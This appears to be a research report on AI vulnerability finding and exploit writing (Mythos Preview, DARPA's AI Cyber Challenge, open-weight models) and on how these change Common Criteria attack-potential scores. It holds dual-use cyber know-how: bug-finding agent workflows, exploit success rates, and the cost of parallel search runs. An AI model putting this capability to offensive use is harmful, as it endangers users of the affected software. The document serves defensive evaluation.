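A language-model bug finder is a language model that can open files, write and run code, and read the results. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple set-up used at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and, in a one-paragraph prompt, essentially asked the model to find a vulnerability.

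The model reads the code for possible flaws. When it finds one, it writes a test that should trigger the flaw and runs the program. If the test doesn't trigger it, the model may add debugging output, revise its guess and try again. It finishes by stating that it found no bug or by writing a report with a demonstration of the bug and steps to reproduce it.

For a large project, the model first rates every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that processes data from the internet gets a 5. Many copies of the model then work in parallel, each on a different file, so that they don't all report the same flaw. A final copy reads each report and decides whether the flaw is real and serious enough to matter.

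Language models sometimes describe convincing flaws that do not exist, so it is important to check their claims by running the program. For memory errors, the sanitizers that fuzzers use show whether the flaw is real. Carlini and colleagues sent Firefox's makers 112 bugs that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found this way, and all were real. Logic flaws, such as a login check that lets the wrong person in, are harder to confirm because the program doesn't crash. Somebody has to compare what the program does with what it is supposed to do.

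A fuzzer is guided only by how a program behaves on each input, while a language model can also work out from the code which input would cause trouble. One of Anthropic's examples comes from FFmpeg, a widely used video library. FFmpeg numbers the slices in each video frame but also uses the number 65,535 to mean "no slice here". If a frame has 65,536 slices, one real slice gets that number, and the program writes outside its memory. Ordinary video has only a few slices per frame, so a fuzzer that mutates video files is very unlikely to produce such a frame. The flaw went unnoticed for 16 years in one of the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world. Anthropic thinks it would be hard to turn into an attack.

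An earlier sign of this advantage came in November 2024, when Google reported that Big Sleep, an agent built by its Project Zero and DeepMind teams, had found a memory error in the database engine SQLite. Google then spent 150 processor-hours fuzzing for the same error without finding it.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The best-controlled evidence comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA's successor to the Cyber Grand Challenge, because the organisers planted flaws and knew where they were. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the August 2025 final using the organisers' database and the finalists' code. Seven systems from the 42 original entrants ran for about 143 hours without human help. They searched real open-source programs written in C and Java, including the network tools curl and Wireshark. Most of the 63 planted flaws were newly written so that they would not be in the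 models' training data. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, according to *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* by ARPA-H, the health research agency that helped run the contest. DARPA says they found 86% of the planted flaws, up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted: ARPA-H counted 18, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects.

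Language models account for only some of these results. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary parallel fuzzer on the same programs under ideal conditions, with 16 processor cores for up to six hours, and it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. It found 32 of the 54 flaws that the competing systems found, and missed the other 22. The models helped most with Java, where the fuzzer found only 4 of 23 flaws and the systems found 14 more. Triggering many of those flaws required file formats or text encodings that random changes rarely get right.

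The systems also had help with 15 of the 22 flaws that the fuzzer could not reach, because those challenges gave them a recent code change and asked whether it had introduced a flaw. Someone evaluating a finished product doesn't get this hint, though an attacker can get one by comparing a program before and after a security update.

DARPA puts the average cost per task at about $152. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines this as the cost of one successful submission, which could be a patch, an input that triggers a flaw, a verdict on a bug report, or a bundle linking these. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws, planted and real, in DARPA's count. A single attacker would probably pay less, since seven systems were searching the same code and some of the money went to patches. The runner-up, Trail of Bits (2025), reports spending $181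 per point, or roughly $40,000 for its 219 points. Its system once scored within five minutes of the start of a task.

Nobody needed any skill during the final, but the teams had up to two years to build their systems, and the organisers supplied the fuzz targets. Building such a system may be getting easier, since a language model wrote over 90% of the code of Fuzzing Brain, which came fourth. The systems were fragile. The second- and third-placed ones stopped working partway through, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

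The contest also tested whether systems could spot false alarms, by asking them to judge 13 bug reports, five of which were wrong. Two systems that relied mainly on a model's opinion judged 10 and 9 correctly. Three others mostly waited until they had an input that triggered the flaw before judging a report. Two of these made no mistakes, although one of them judged only one report. The third endorsed two false reports.

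A system in the contest could score for a flaw without building a working attack. It only needed an input that made the program misbehave, usually by crashing it.

### From a flaw to a working attack

Building an exploit, a working attack that uses a flaw, is often harder than finding the flaw. Modern operating systems and browsers have several layers of defence, and an attacker may have to combine several flaws to get through them. Until early 2026, language models were much worse at building exploits than at finding flaws. In Anthropic's internal tests, Claude Opus 4.6 almost never succeeded in building an exploit unaided.

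Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and at first gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most worried by the model's ability both to turn individual flaws into the building blocks of an attack and to assemble those blocks into a complete attack.

One comparison used flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test left out the browser's sandbox, which isolates a web page from the rest of the computer, so these exploits would not have been enough to take over a real user's machine.

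In another test, each model made one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs that OSS-Fuzz covers. Anthropic graded the worst crash in each program on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control over what the program does next. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes in the two lowest grades and ten in the highest, or about 60 minor crashes for every case of full control. Opus 4.6 reached grade 3 once and never went higher.

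Carlini and colleagues also give figures for several individual targets:

| Target | What Mythos Preview produced | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely | – | under $20,000 for 1,000 runs |
| FFmpeg | several important flaws | – | about $10,000 for several hundred runs |
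| FreeBSD, another operating system | a 17-year-old flaw and an attack that takes over a server from the internet | several hours | – |
| Linux, starting from a known flaw | an attack that gives an ordinary user full control of the machine | half a day | under $1,000 |
| Linux, combining two known flaws | the same | under a day | under $2,000 |

The single run that found the worst OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50. Anthropic warns that this number makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody knows beforehand which run will succeed. An attacker would have to budget for the whole search. But the runs are independent, so an attacker with enough money can do them at the same time and finish the search in hours rather than weeks. The elapsed time in the rating therefore depends largely on the attacker's budget.

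The FreeBSD case is the most striking because the model found the flaw and wrote the attack from one request, without human help. It was also a fairly easy case, because several defences that usually stop this kind of attack happened not to cover that piece of code. The two Linux attacks started from flaws that others had already found and fixed, and they needed a permission that most well-secured machines don't grant. But when Anthropic gave the model 100 known Linux flaws and asked which looked exploitable, it picked 40 and produced a working attack for more than half of them.

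Carlini and colleagues say that the model wrote some exploits in hours that expert testers thought would have taken them weeks. The testers did not build the same exploits for comparison, but theirs is the most direct estimate available of how much expert time a model can replace, which an evaluator has to estimate.

Language models can find bugs without the source code. A model can reconstruct plausible source code from a compiled program and search that for bugs, then check suspected bugs against the original program. Anthropic says it found flaws this way in closed-source browsers, operating systems and phone firmware, but it had not published the details because the makers had not yet fixed the flaws.

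### Outside the laboratory

The UK government's hackathons give a better idea of what happens when ordinary organisations try this than Anthropic's work does, because Anthropic's researchers know their own model well and chose their own targets. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*, reports that teams met weekly to scan the public code of nine government departments and recorded 407 findings. The worst would have let an attacker bypass a login, read private data or run code on a government server. Some were already known and contained by other safeguards. The departments fixed all the critical and high-risk flaws that they judged exploitable.

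The models cost £13,000 for the whole project, or about £32 per finding. This excludes staff time, which probably cost more.

The teams could build whatever tools they liked. One ran conventional scanners first, then had a model combine the results into possible attack paths. Another built a six-stage process in which each stage challenged the previous stage's results. The organisers concluded that many models, including some slightly behind the best, scan code about equally well if the task is well designed. They also concluded that results still depend on human expertise, since people had to break the problem into parts and supply context. But in the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, the organisers also described the newest models as a "step-change".

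Software companies now use these tools on a much larger scale. In early 2026, Google built a system around its Gemini model to search Chrome's code. It found a flaw more than 13 years old that could have let a malicious page escape the sandbox and read files on the computer, according to Security Affairs' *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs*. The Star's *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026) reports that one Chrome update fixed 433 security bugs, compared with 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier. Chrome's director of engineering attributed the increase to better models and more investment in using them. Microsoft disclosed 642 bugs in July, nearly five times as many as a year before, but declined to comment, so AI's share of that increase is less clear.

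### How much skill does the user need?

The expertise score depends on who can carry out an attack with a model's help, and there is little evidence about this. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening to find a way to run code remotely on a target and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. They don't say how many engineers tried this or how often the attempts failed.

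These engineers built software at an AI company, so they knew how programs behave, and their colleagues had already set up the tools. In Common Criteria terms, they were probably closer to "proficient" than to "layman". Their experience suggests that a proficient person can now do some of an expert's work, but it is weaker evidence of what someone with no technical background can do.

The hackathon organisers and Anthropic had different jobs, which may explain why the organisers' emphasis on human expertise seems to conflict with Anthropic's account. A government department wants to find every serious flaw in its systems and fix them in a sensible order, which takes judgement, while an attacker needs only one flaw that works. A person who adds little to the model's output may therefore do badly at the department's job but well enough at the attacker's.

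The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has also tested models working alone. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that in 2025 it tested the first model able to complete cyber tasks that typically require more than ten years of human experience. If a model can finish such a task unaided, the user may only need to know what to ask for.

Using an exploit developed with AI can still require skill. In May 2026 Google reported the first case in which it believed an attacker had used AI to develop an exploit for a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker did not yet know about. The exploit bypassed two-factor login in a popular tool for managing servers. The criminals planned to use it widely, but their own mistakes probably hindered them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). Google told the maker about the flaw, and says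 in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* that this may have prevented the attack.

A controlled trial would settle much of this. Researchers could give laymen, proficient people and experts the same product, let half of each group use a model, and record who succeeds and how long it takes. These groups match the levels in the points table. The engineers' overnight exploit and the hackathons had no comparison groups, so we can't tell from them how many points a model removes.

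### How soon can anyone download such a model?

Anthropic could decide who used Mythos Preview because it ran the model on its own computers. But anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run the model privately and modify it, so its developer cannot block a user or withdraw the model later.

The best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. One of the institute's methods used 70 tasks at four levels of difficulty. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released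 in June 2026, matched February's Claude Opus 4.6 on these tasks.

Opus 4.6 could find flaws but could rarely exploit them. GLM-5.2 matched it on those tasks, but that does not show that GLM-5.2 could do what Mythos Preview did. If the six- or seven-month gap also holds for exploits, an open-weight model with Mythos Preview's abilities would have been expected in October or November 2026.

Some evidence suggests that this happened. Mozilla publishes security fixes for Firefox in its public code before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported on October 29 that GLM 5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, and that the victim only had to click once. This is easier than discovering a new flaw, since the fix shows where the old one was, but it still requires writing a working exploit, which Opus 4.6 had nearly always failed to do.

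Companies that run their own models can refuse dangerous requests and suspend users who keep making them. A downloaded model may lack these safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Restricting a strong model may therefore delay attackers by about half a year, which is short compared with the time many certified products stay in service.

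### What has happened in real attacks

Google's threat researchers looked for effects of AI bug finding outside the laboratory by studying flaws disclosed between January 2025 and August 2026 (*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, 2026). Markovic (2026) reports their main figures in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*. Monthly disclosures more than doubled, from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Half of the flaws that the researchers thought AI had probably discovered would let an attacker run code on the target remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws.

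The researchers caution that this difference largely reflects which software people search with the tools. AI projects often search infrastructure and other sensitive code, where any flaw is likely to be serious. The researchers probably also missed many AI discoveries, because the public catalogue of vulnerabilities has no standard label for them and cloud providers often fix flaws without listing them.

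Attacks increased much more slowly than disclosures. Google recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026 had led to a known attack. Greig (2026), in *Google*, quotes the researchers as suggesting that attackers may be using AI to study published fixes rather than to look for new flaws. For example, an AI agent had found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and attackers were exploiting it within four days of its disclosure.

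The Firefox exploits and the code-change challenges in DARPA's contest both fit this pattern, because the model had a rough location for the flaw. Every security fix released after a product is certified gives a similar hint about the certified version, which some customers may still be running.

By November, Google had seen attackers use groups of cooperating AI agents to speed up multi-step intrusions, according to Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*.

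### Reasons for doubt

Sceptics point out that the flood of AI discoveries has not led to a flood of attacks. The security company VulnCheck identified 1,061 vulnerabilities from the first half of 2026 that people had found with AI's help. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all vulnerabilities, as CyberScoop reports. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the analysis, called AI-assisted discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence available today", in a passage that The Next Web quotes. (Google's rate is much lower than VulnCheck's. VulnCheck counted 495 exploited vulnerabilities in six months and Google 141 in eight, so they evidently use different standards.)

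Garrity's figures are a good reason not to expect a wave of attacks after every announcement. They matter less for a security rating, which doesn't depend on how likely an attack is. The figures also include only reported flaws, so a flaw that attackers find with a model and keep secret won't be counted until someone notices the attack.

Another doubt is that companies announce more than others can check. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for using Mythos Preview defensively, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that only 126 had become published entries in the vulnerability catalogue. Anthropic sells language models, so it benefits when people believe they are powerful. In April it could not describe most of its findings because developers had fixed fewer than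 1% of them. Instead, it published digital fingerprints of some reports, which prove that a report existed at the time but not that it is correct.

Part of the gap comes from checking the reports. Chrome's security team used to spend 5 to 30 minutes sorting each bug report, according to Security Affairs. At that rate, sorting 23,000 findings would take about 1,900 to 11,500 hours, not counting fixes. Anthropic hired professional testers to check its reports before sending them out, partly to avoid overwhelming the volunteers who maintain open-source software. The testers agreed exactly with the model's severity estimate in 89% of 198 sampled reports. This is encouraging, but Anthropic was paying the testers, and the sample is small compared with 23,000 findings.

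False and trivial reports still burden maintainers, especially when the sender has not tested them. The hackathon organisers found that models produce possible flaws faster than people can check them. Automatic repair doesn't remove the problem, because patches can pass every automatic test and still be wrong. When Zhang and colleagues had two coding agents patch the contest's planted flaws, manual review found that 38% and 46% of the patches that passed those tests were wrong. Attackers can discard false alarms with little effort and don't have to repair anything, so maintainers' complaints are weak evidence that attacks remain difficult.

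The tests were also easier than attacking many real targets. DARPA's contest provided source code and ready-made fuzz targets, and the UK teams searched public code. In a real network, an attacker may have to find the vulnerable program first and avoid detection while attacking it. These objections apply most strongly to attacks on whole organisations. A product evaluation is closer to the test conditions because the evaluator has the product and often its source code.

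Results also vary widely between targets. Some of DARPA's planted flaws required cryptographic calculations that the models kept getting wrong, and none of the systems found them. Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a working remote attack, because Linux has several layers of defence. It failed to build a working exploit for a flaw in a program that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart. An evaluator can't assume that the cost of an attack on FreeBSD applies to a better-defended product.

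Reports of failures like these can become outdated quickly. The UK AI Security Institute measured cyber tasks by how long a human expert would need, and estimated that the length of task models can complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. On that trend, models in December 2026 would complete tasks about twice as long as models could in April. Progress on a particular task can be far more abrupt. Anthropic's count of Firefox exploits rose from 2 to 181 between one model and the next.

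## What happens to a rating when a machine supplies the time and skill?

An evaluator who accepts these results can use them to rescore an attack with the points table. The attacks and speed-ups below are invented to illustrate how scores under the 2022 table change when a machine does part of the work.

### How much of a score comes from effort?

Time and expertise can add at most 27 points to a rating: 19 for an attack that takes more than six months and 8 for one that requires experts in several fields. *Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification*, by Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro, gives a maximum of 57 for all five factors, so these two account for a little under half of the possible total. The top band, Beyond High, begins at 25, so time and expertise alone can place an attack in it. They are the only factors that add points when the software is public, anyone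 can reach it over a network, and ordinary tools are enough to attack it.

An attack on a network program often needs just one kind of expert. If it scores points only for time and expertise, the most it can score is 19 + 6 = 25, the lowest score that AVA_VAN.5 allows. The score drops to 23 if the attack takes six months rather than longer, or to 22 if a proficient person can do it instead of an expert. Either change would make the product fail AVA_VAN.5, so a machine doesn't have to be very good to matter at the top level.

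### Three attacks, scored again

| Attack | By hand | With a machine | AVA_VAN levels met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month attack on public software | three months, expert: 10 + 6 = 16 | one day, proficient: 0 + 3 = 3 | 1 to 3 before, none after |
| 200-day attack on public software | 200 days, expert: 19 + 6 = 25 | 20 days, expert: 4 + 6 = 10 | 1 to 5 before, 1 and 2 after |
| Hardware attack with 24 points from other factors | three months, expert: 24 + 16 = 40 | one day, proficient: 24 + 3 = 27 | 1 to 5 before and after |

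The three-month attack is the baseline from the start of the report. Its new inputs, one day and a proficient user, roughly match the case of the Anthropic engineers who asked for an exploit in the evening and had one in the morning. That case is weak evidence about skill, so we can check how much the result depends on it. If the machine saves time but an expert still has to run it, the score is 0 + 6 = 6, and the product still fails every level. If the machine replaces the expert but saves no time, the score is 10 + 3 = 13, and the product keeps AVA_VAN.1 and 2. Most of the drop in the score comes from the time saved, for which the evidence is better.

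A smaller time saving than three months to one day can also be enough to make a product fail. A product fails at every level if an expert can complete a known attack on this kind of software within two weeks, a proficient person within a month, or a layman within two months.

For the 200-day attack, the expert stays and only the time changes. The score then falls unevenly:

| Speed-up | Time | Score | AVA_VAN levels met |
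|---|---|---|---|
| none | 200 days | 25 | 1 to 5 |
| 2 times | 100 days | 19 | 1 to 3 |
| 5 times | 40 days | 13 | 1 and 2 |
| 10 times | 20 days | 10 | 1 and 2 |
| 20 times | 10 days | 8 | none |

Doubling the expert's speed lowers the product's rating by two levels. Going from five times the speed to ten times doesn't change the rating, but going to twenty times removes all the levels that are left. Anthropic's testers thought that some exploits the model wrote in hours would have taken them weeks. A tenfold speed-up is therefore a plausible assumption for writing exploits, though it might be too high for finding a flaw in a well-defended product.

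The table also gives the same 19 points to every attack that takes longer than six months, so an attack needing 200 days of expert work and one needing 2,000 days both score 25. If a tool makes both attacks ten times faster, the shorter one drops to 10 points and the longer one stays at 25. The same tool can therefore sharply lower one product's rating and leave another's unchanged, even if the two started with identical ratings, and the score doesn't show which product is at risk.

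Long attack times are also the least certain, because evaluators rarely observe them. ENISA writes in its smartcard rules that an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a product, so any longer time is an extrapolation. ENISA accepts the highest time rating, for attacks of over four months, only if measurements or analysis support a rationale for scaling up the time. Even a careful extrapolation from human work may be of little use once a machine does the work.

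### How safe are the other 24 points?

The hardware attack looks likely to stay difficult even if a machine supplies the time and skill, because it also needs sensitive design data (7 points), more than a hundred samples of the product (10) and bespoke equipment (7). Even if a layman could do the rest in a day, the attack would score 24, and the product would lose only AVA_VAN.5.

But the factors can substitute for one another, and that includes the ones that seem to have nothing to do with effort. An attacker without the design documents may be able to work out the design from the product itself. In its guidance on hardware devices with security boxes, such as payment terminals, ENISA requires the person scoring an attack to state why a combination of time and expertise could not replace the critical information. That used to be a fairly easy question to answer, since reverse engineering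 was slow. Language models can now reconstruct plausible source code from a compiled program. If a proficient person with a model could recover the design and finish the attack within a week, the design data would no longer count, and the score would be:

0 + 10 + 7 + 1 + 3 = 21

The product then fails AVA_VAN.5. ENISA also notes in the same guidance that bespoke equipment may have to count as specialised if an attacker can rent it. The equipment would then score 4 points instead of 7, which lowers the total to 18, and the product would also fail AVA_VAN.4.

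The points for access can also depend on time. If access was difficult because the attacker needed the device for a month, and not because of the number of samples, a faster attack needs less access. Cutting the month to a week lowers this factor from 10 points to 4 and the total to 12. The drop from 40 to 12 depends on several favourable assumptions, though. Faster programming doesn't stop a real chip from destroying itself under attack, so the score holds up to the extent that the obstacles are physical.

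### Is the model equipment, expertise or time?

So far the model itself has added no points to the rating, as if it were an ordinary tool like a debugger. The 2022 methodology doesn't mention language models, and an evaluator could plausibly put one in any of three places in the table.

Equipment is the obvious place. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board counts software as equipment, and ENISA explicitly includes cloud and online services for smartcards. A tool is bespoke if, among other things, its makers control its distribution. That was a fair description of Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. At the end of May the Dutch research organisation TNO (2026) wrote that Anthropic was sharing it only with major US technology companies. A model that anyone can buy or download is standard equipment. Here is the three-month attack again, done in a day by a proficient user:

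| How the evaluator classes the model | Score | AVA_VAN levels met |
|---|---|---|
| Bespoke equipment, because its distribution is restricted | 3 + 7 = 10 | 1 and 2 |
| Specialised equipment, because attackers can get it with some effort | 3 + 4 = 7 | none |
| Standard equipment, because it is on general sale | 3 + 0 = 3 | none |

A product could thus pass at AVA_VAN.2 one day and fail the next because an AI company in another country started selling a model, even though neither the product nor the flaw had changed. In a sense this is right, because the attack did become available to more people. But it is an odd property for a certificate, since neither the developer nor the certification body can control when such a model goes on sale.

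The jump could be larger under the smartcard rules, where ENISA writes that using bespoke equipment should lead to at least a Moderate attack potential. If the same minimum applied here, using the restricted model would raise the attack from 10 points to Moderate, and the product would keep AVA_VAN.3 until the release.

The middle row describes a real situation. LRQA's *The Defender's Window*, a consultancy's threat report, describes three tiers of access to models with strong hacking skills: a programme open only to about 50 firms, another open to thousands of verified defenders, and the public models. These tiers fit the equipment classes quite well. LRQA adds that, for a user with the right expertise, the public tier may be much closer to the top than people think.

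That remark matters because a rating depends on the successful attack with the lowest score. A proficient person with a restricted model scores 10. An expert who needs two weeks with a public model scores 2 + 6 = 8. If such an expert exists, the product fails whatever the restricted model's class. Restricting a model protects a rating only when no expert can do the same job about as quickly with tools anyone can buy.

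The protection also runs out as open-weight models catch up. LRQA expects the defenders' advantage to last 12 to 18 months from early 2026, but it could be shorter, given the measured gap of about half a year. Certificates are typically valid for five years, according to Malacario and colleagues. An evaluator who gives a model 7 points for its restricted distribution is basing a five-year certificate on protection that may last less than two years.

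Another problem with treating a model as an expensive instrument is that better models require less expertise from their users, while better laboratory equipment usually requires more. A focused ion beam, which can cut and rewire a chip, takes long experience to use, so ENISA expects some consistency between the scores for equipment and expertise.

### Whose expertise counts?

An evaluator could instead count the model as the expert, since the strongest models can do much of what the smartcard rules expect of an expert. The three-month attack would then score 0 + 6 = 6, still a failing score.

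We think this is the weakest of the options. The points for expertise make sense because experts are scarce and an attacker has to hire or become one. A model on general sale is not scarce, since thousands of people can use it at once. It seems better to score the skill the attacker still has to supply, which for now is often that of a proficient person.

*LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, compares two general methods for rating vulnerabilities, only one of which scores the attacker's skill. It suggests one can argue that, with so many exploits available and language models to help, attacker knowledge is no longer an obstacle worth considering, at least for some attacks, and that the resources an attack requires may matter more.

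Dropping expertise from the Common Criteria table would lower the maximum score for an attack on public, reachable software from 27 points to 19, the top of the Moderate band. Any known attack on such a product, however long it took, would then rule out AVA_VAN.4 and 5. That seems too drastic while models still fail on well-defended targets and experts still affect the results.

### A thousand runs at once

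In *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (2026), Jeremy O'Donoghue, who chairs a group of attack experts at GlobalPlatform, an industry body for secure devices, lists what someone needs to find a vulnerability and build an exploit. He puts "Agentic AI (new topic)" under the time factor, next to the complexity of the code. This is sensible because the tools mostly save time, but it leaves open how much an hour of machine work should count toward a rating.

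Under ENISA's guidance on security boxes, evaluators count hours of actual labour, with 8 hours to a day and 180 to a month. If part of the attack runs unattended, they divide the elapsed hours by three, because a computer can work 24 hours a day and a person about eight.

Suppose that finding a flaw takes 1,000 runs of a model, each lasting three hours. Running them one after another on one machine takes 3,000 hours. Dividing by three gives 1,000 hours, or about five and a half months, which scores 17 points in the general table. A proficient user adds 3 points, so the attack scores 20 and the product meets AVA_VAN.4. If the attacker instead starts all 1,000 runs together, they finish in three hours. Time then scores 0, and the attack scores 3 if the model counts as standard equipment. Even if the attacker's computing power counted as specialised equipment, the total would be only 7.

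If the provider charges by use, both searches cost the same. They consist of the same runs and find the same flaw, yet one is rated 17 points harder than the other. The evaluator should assume the easier attack, so the lower score is correct for any attacker who can pay for 1,000 runs at once. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD was about this size and cost under $20,000.

The table has no row for money, which affects the rating only through equipment, and the smartcard rules rate equipment by its purchase price. ENISA specifies that this is not the cost of an attack. The difference hardly matters for a fuzzer or a microscope, because a year's use adds little to the purchase price. A model billed by use has no purchase price but a large running cost, so an attacker may spend $20,000 on it without buying any equipment.

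### Who pays for building the tool?

Training the model and building the system that runs it took experts in several fields more than six months. If that work counted towards each attack, every attack with the tool would score 27, and no rating would be at risk.

The smartcard rules count such development work only until a date that the certification bodies set. The final version of these rules has applied since 16 December 2025, according to ENISA's web page *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024, since updated). This time limit is reasonable for a new laser attack on a chip, which one laboratory invents and others copy over several years.

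Under the general table, the rule causes a sudden drop in the score of an attack that uses a bug finder a team of experts spent two years building. The attack scores at least 19 + 6 = 25 before the date, which threatens no level, and 3 after it. A committee's decision therefore lowers the score by at least 22 points, three times as much as an AI company's decision to release a model.

Some of the work should still count toward the score after that date. ENISA requires separate points when an evaluator has to adapt specialised analysis software to the particular product. For a language-model bug finder, this would include writing a test environment for an unusual device or teaching the system an undocumented protocol. Training the model would not count, because developers don't train large language models to attack one particular product.

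ENISA also warns laboratories not to confuse their own abilities with those of attackers. The score should reflect how difficult the attack is for people outside the laboratory. A laboratory with a private bug finder, or with early access to a restricted model, therefore has to estimate how long outsiders would need with the tools they can get, rather than record how long its own attack took. This estimate changes every few months.

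### When someone publishes the flaw

The effort needed to identify an attack protects a product only while the attack is secret. The smartcard rules are based on the worst case, in which the first attacker shares everything with the next. Malacario and colleagues apply similar reasoning to flaws in the public catalogue. Identifying a public flaw takes no time, because someone has already found it, and a public exploit also lowers the expertise an attacker needs.

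Suppose the three months in our baseline consist of eleven weeks to find the flaw and two to write the exploit. Once the flaw is public, only the two weeks remain, and the score drops from 16 to 2 + 6 = 8. Once a working exploit is public, a proficient person can probably use it within a day, and the score is 3.

That is the same 3 points as in the machine's case, and the second attacker needs no AI. So a machine can ruin a rating indirectly. Once one researcher finds the flaw with a model and publishes it, the attack takes little effort even for people without access to the model. Publication has always had this effect, but people now publish more flaws.

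### Known flaws and flaws nobody looked for

A certified product can lose its rating in two ways. A known residual vulnerability may become easy to exploit, or someone may find a flaw that the evaluators missed.

The known flaws are the easier problem, since the certification body can rescore the recorded ones and the developer can fix the worst. But some flaws may not be on record. CSEC, for example, asks only for flaws one band above the assumed attacker, so those further up need not be recorded. The 200-day attack started in the Beyond High band, and a tenfold speed-up moved it down three bands to Enhanced-Basic. In a product certified at AVA_VAN.3, where evaluators have to report only flaws in the Moderate band, nobody needed to record this attack, but the product now fails because of it.

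Evaluators may also have seen a flaw and dismissed it because it was useless on its own. O'Donoghue describes an attack that used four vulnerabilities against the protected area of a Qualcomm phone processor, each of which scored only 6 to 8 points for identification on the smartcard scale. He writes that successful remote attacks on such areas are rare in the field and that almost all of them combine several flaws. He complains that the smartcard method doesn't really consider attacks with several parts.

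The arithmetic supports his view. In its guidance on security boxes, ENISA forbids evaluators to score each step separately and add up the points, because expertise and tools would then count several times. A chain of flaws therefore gains points mainly through the extra time. If four flaws each take an expert three weeks, each scores 10 on its own, with 4 points for time and 6 for the other factors. Together they take twelve weeks, so the chain scores 10 + 6 = 16, which is the same as our baseline. If a proficient person with a model can deal with each flaw in a day, the whole chain takes four days and scores 1 + 3 = 4. Anthropic's researchers worried most about this ability to assemble small flaws into a complete attack.

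A flaw that nobody has found cannot be rescored. A product certified at AVA_VAN.3 might have the 16-point attack as its only recorded weakness but also contain an unknown flaw that would take an expert five months to find and exploit. That flaw would score 15 + 6 = 21 points, but if a model found it overnight, it would score 3. The certification body could have reviewed its files the day before, with up-to-date assumptions about AI, and seen no sign of the flaw.

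How likely this is depends on how hard the evaluators looked, and the lower levels require little. For AVA_VAN.1 and 2, the Common Criteria Maintenance Board expects evaluators to know about flaws reported on a security mailing list or in a regular bulletin. It expects them to read conference papers and university theses only from AVA_VAN.3 up. A language model has probably read many of both. Even at AVA_VAN.5, ENISA suggests only about three person-months of testing for a new smartcard chip, on top of the vulnerability analysis. That is a lot of work for people, but an attacker with a modest budget can now put far more hours than that into a software search.

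Missed flaws are probably a bigger problem than outdated scores. Updating existing scores takes little effort and is worth doing, but nobody had listed the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD or the 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, so an update would not have caught them.

### Has the method failed, or only its inputs?

A defender of the ratings can reply that the method is sound and only its inputs are out of date. Evaluators use the table to score how long an attack takes and what skill it needs. If an attack that used to take an expert three months now takes a proficient person a day, the evaluator should enter the new values, and the table will correctly show that the product fails.

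There is a lot in favour of this. An evaluator can give the three-month attack 3 points under the existing rules. People in the field have also known for years that ratings decay. In a paper on identity documents, the smartcard industry's association Eurosmart (2022) called the "security erosion" of a chip's software inevitable, because a passport is usually valid for ten years and new exploitable flaws turn up in that time. Malacario and colleagues explain that, under the EUCC, a certificate holder should respond to each applicable vulnerability by having the attack potential recalculated, as we did above.

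The reply is right for one known attack on one day, but it doesn't ensure that two evaluators will agree. With identical facts about the attack, the three-month example scored 3, 6, 7 or 10 depending on how the evaluator classified the model, and the thousand runs scored 3 or 20 depending on whether they ran at the same time. Better measurements wouldn't settle these differences, because they concern what the factors mean, which someone has to decide.

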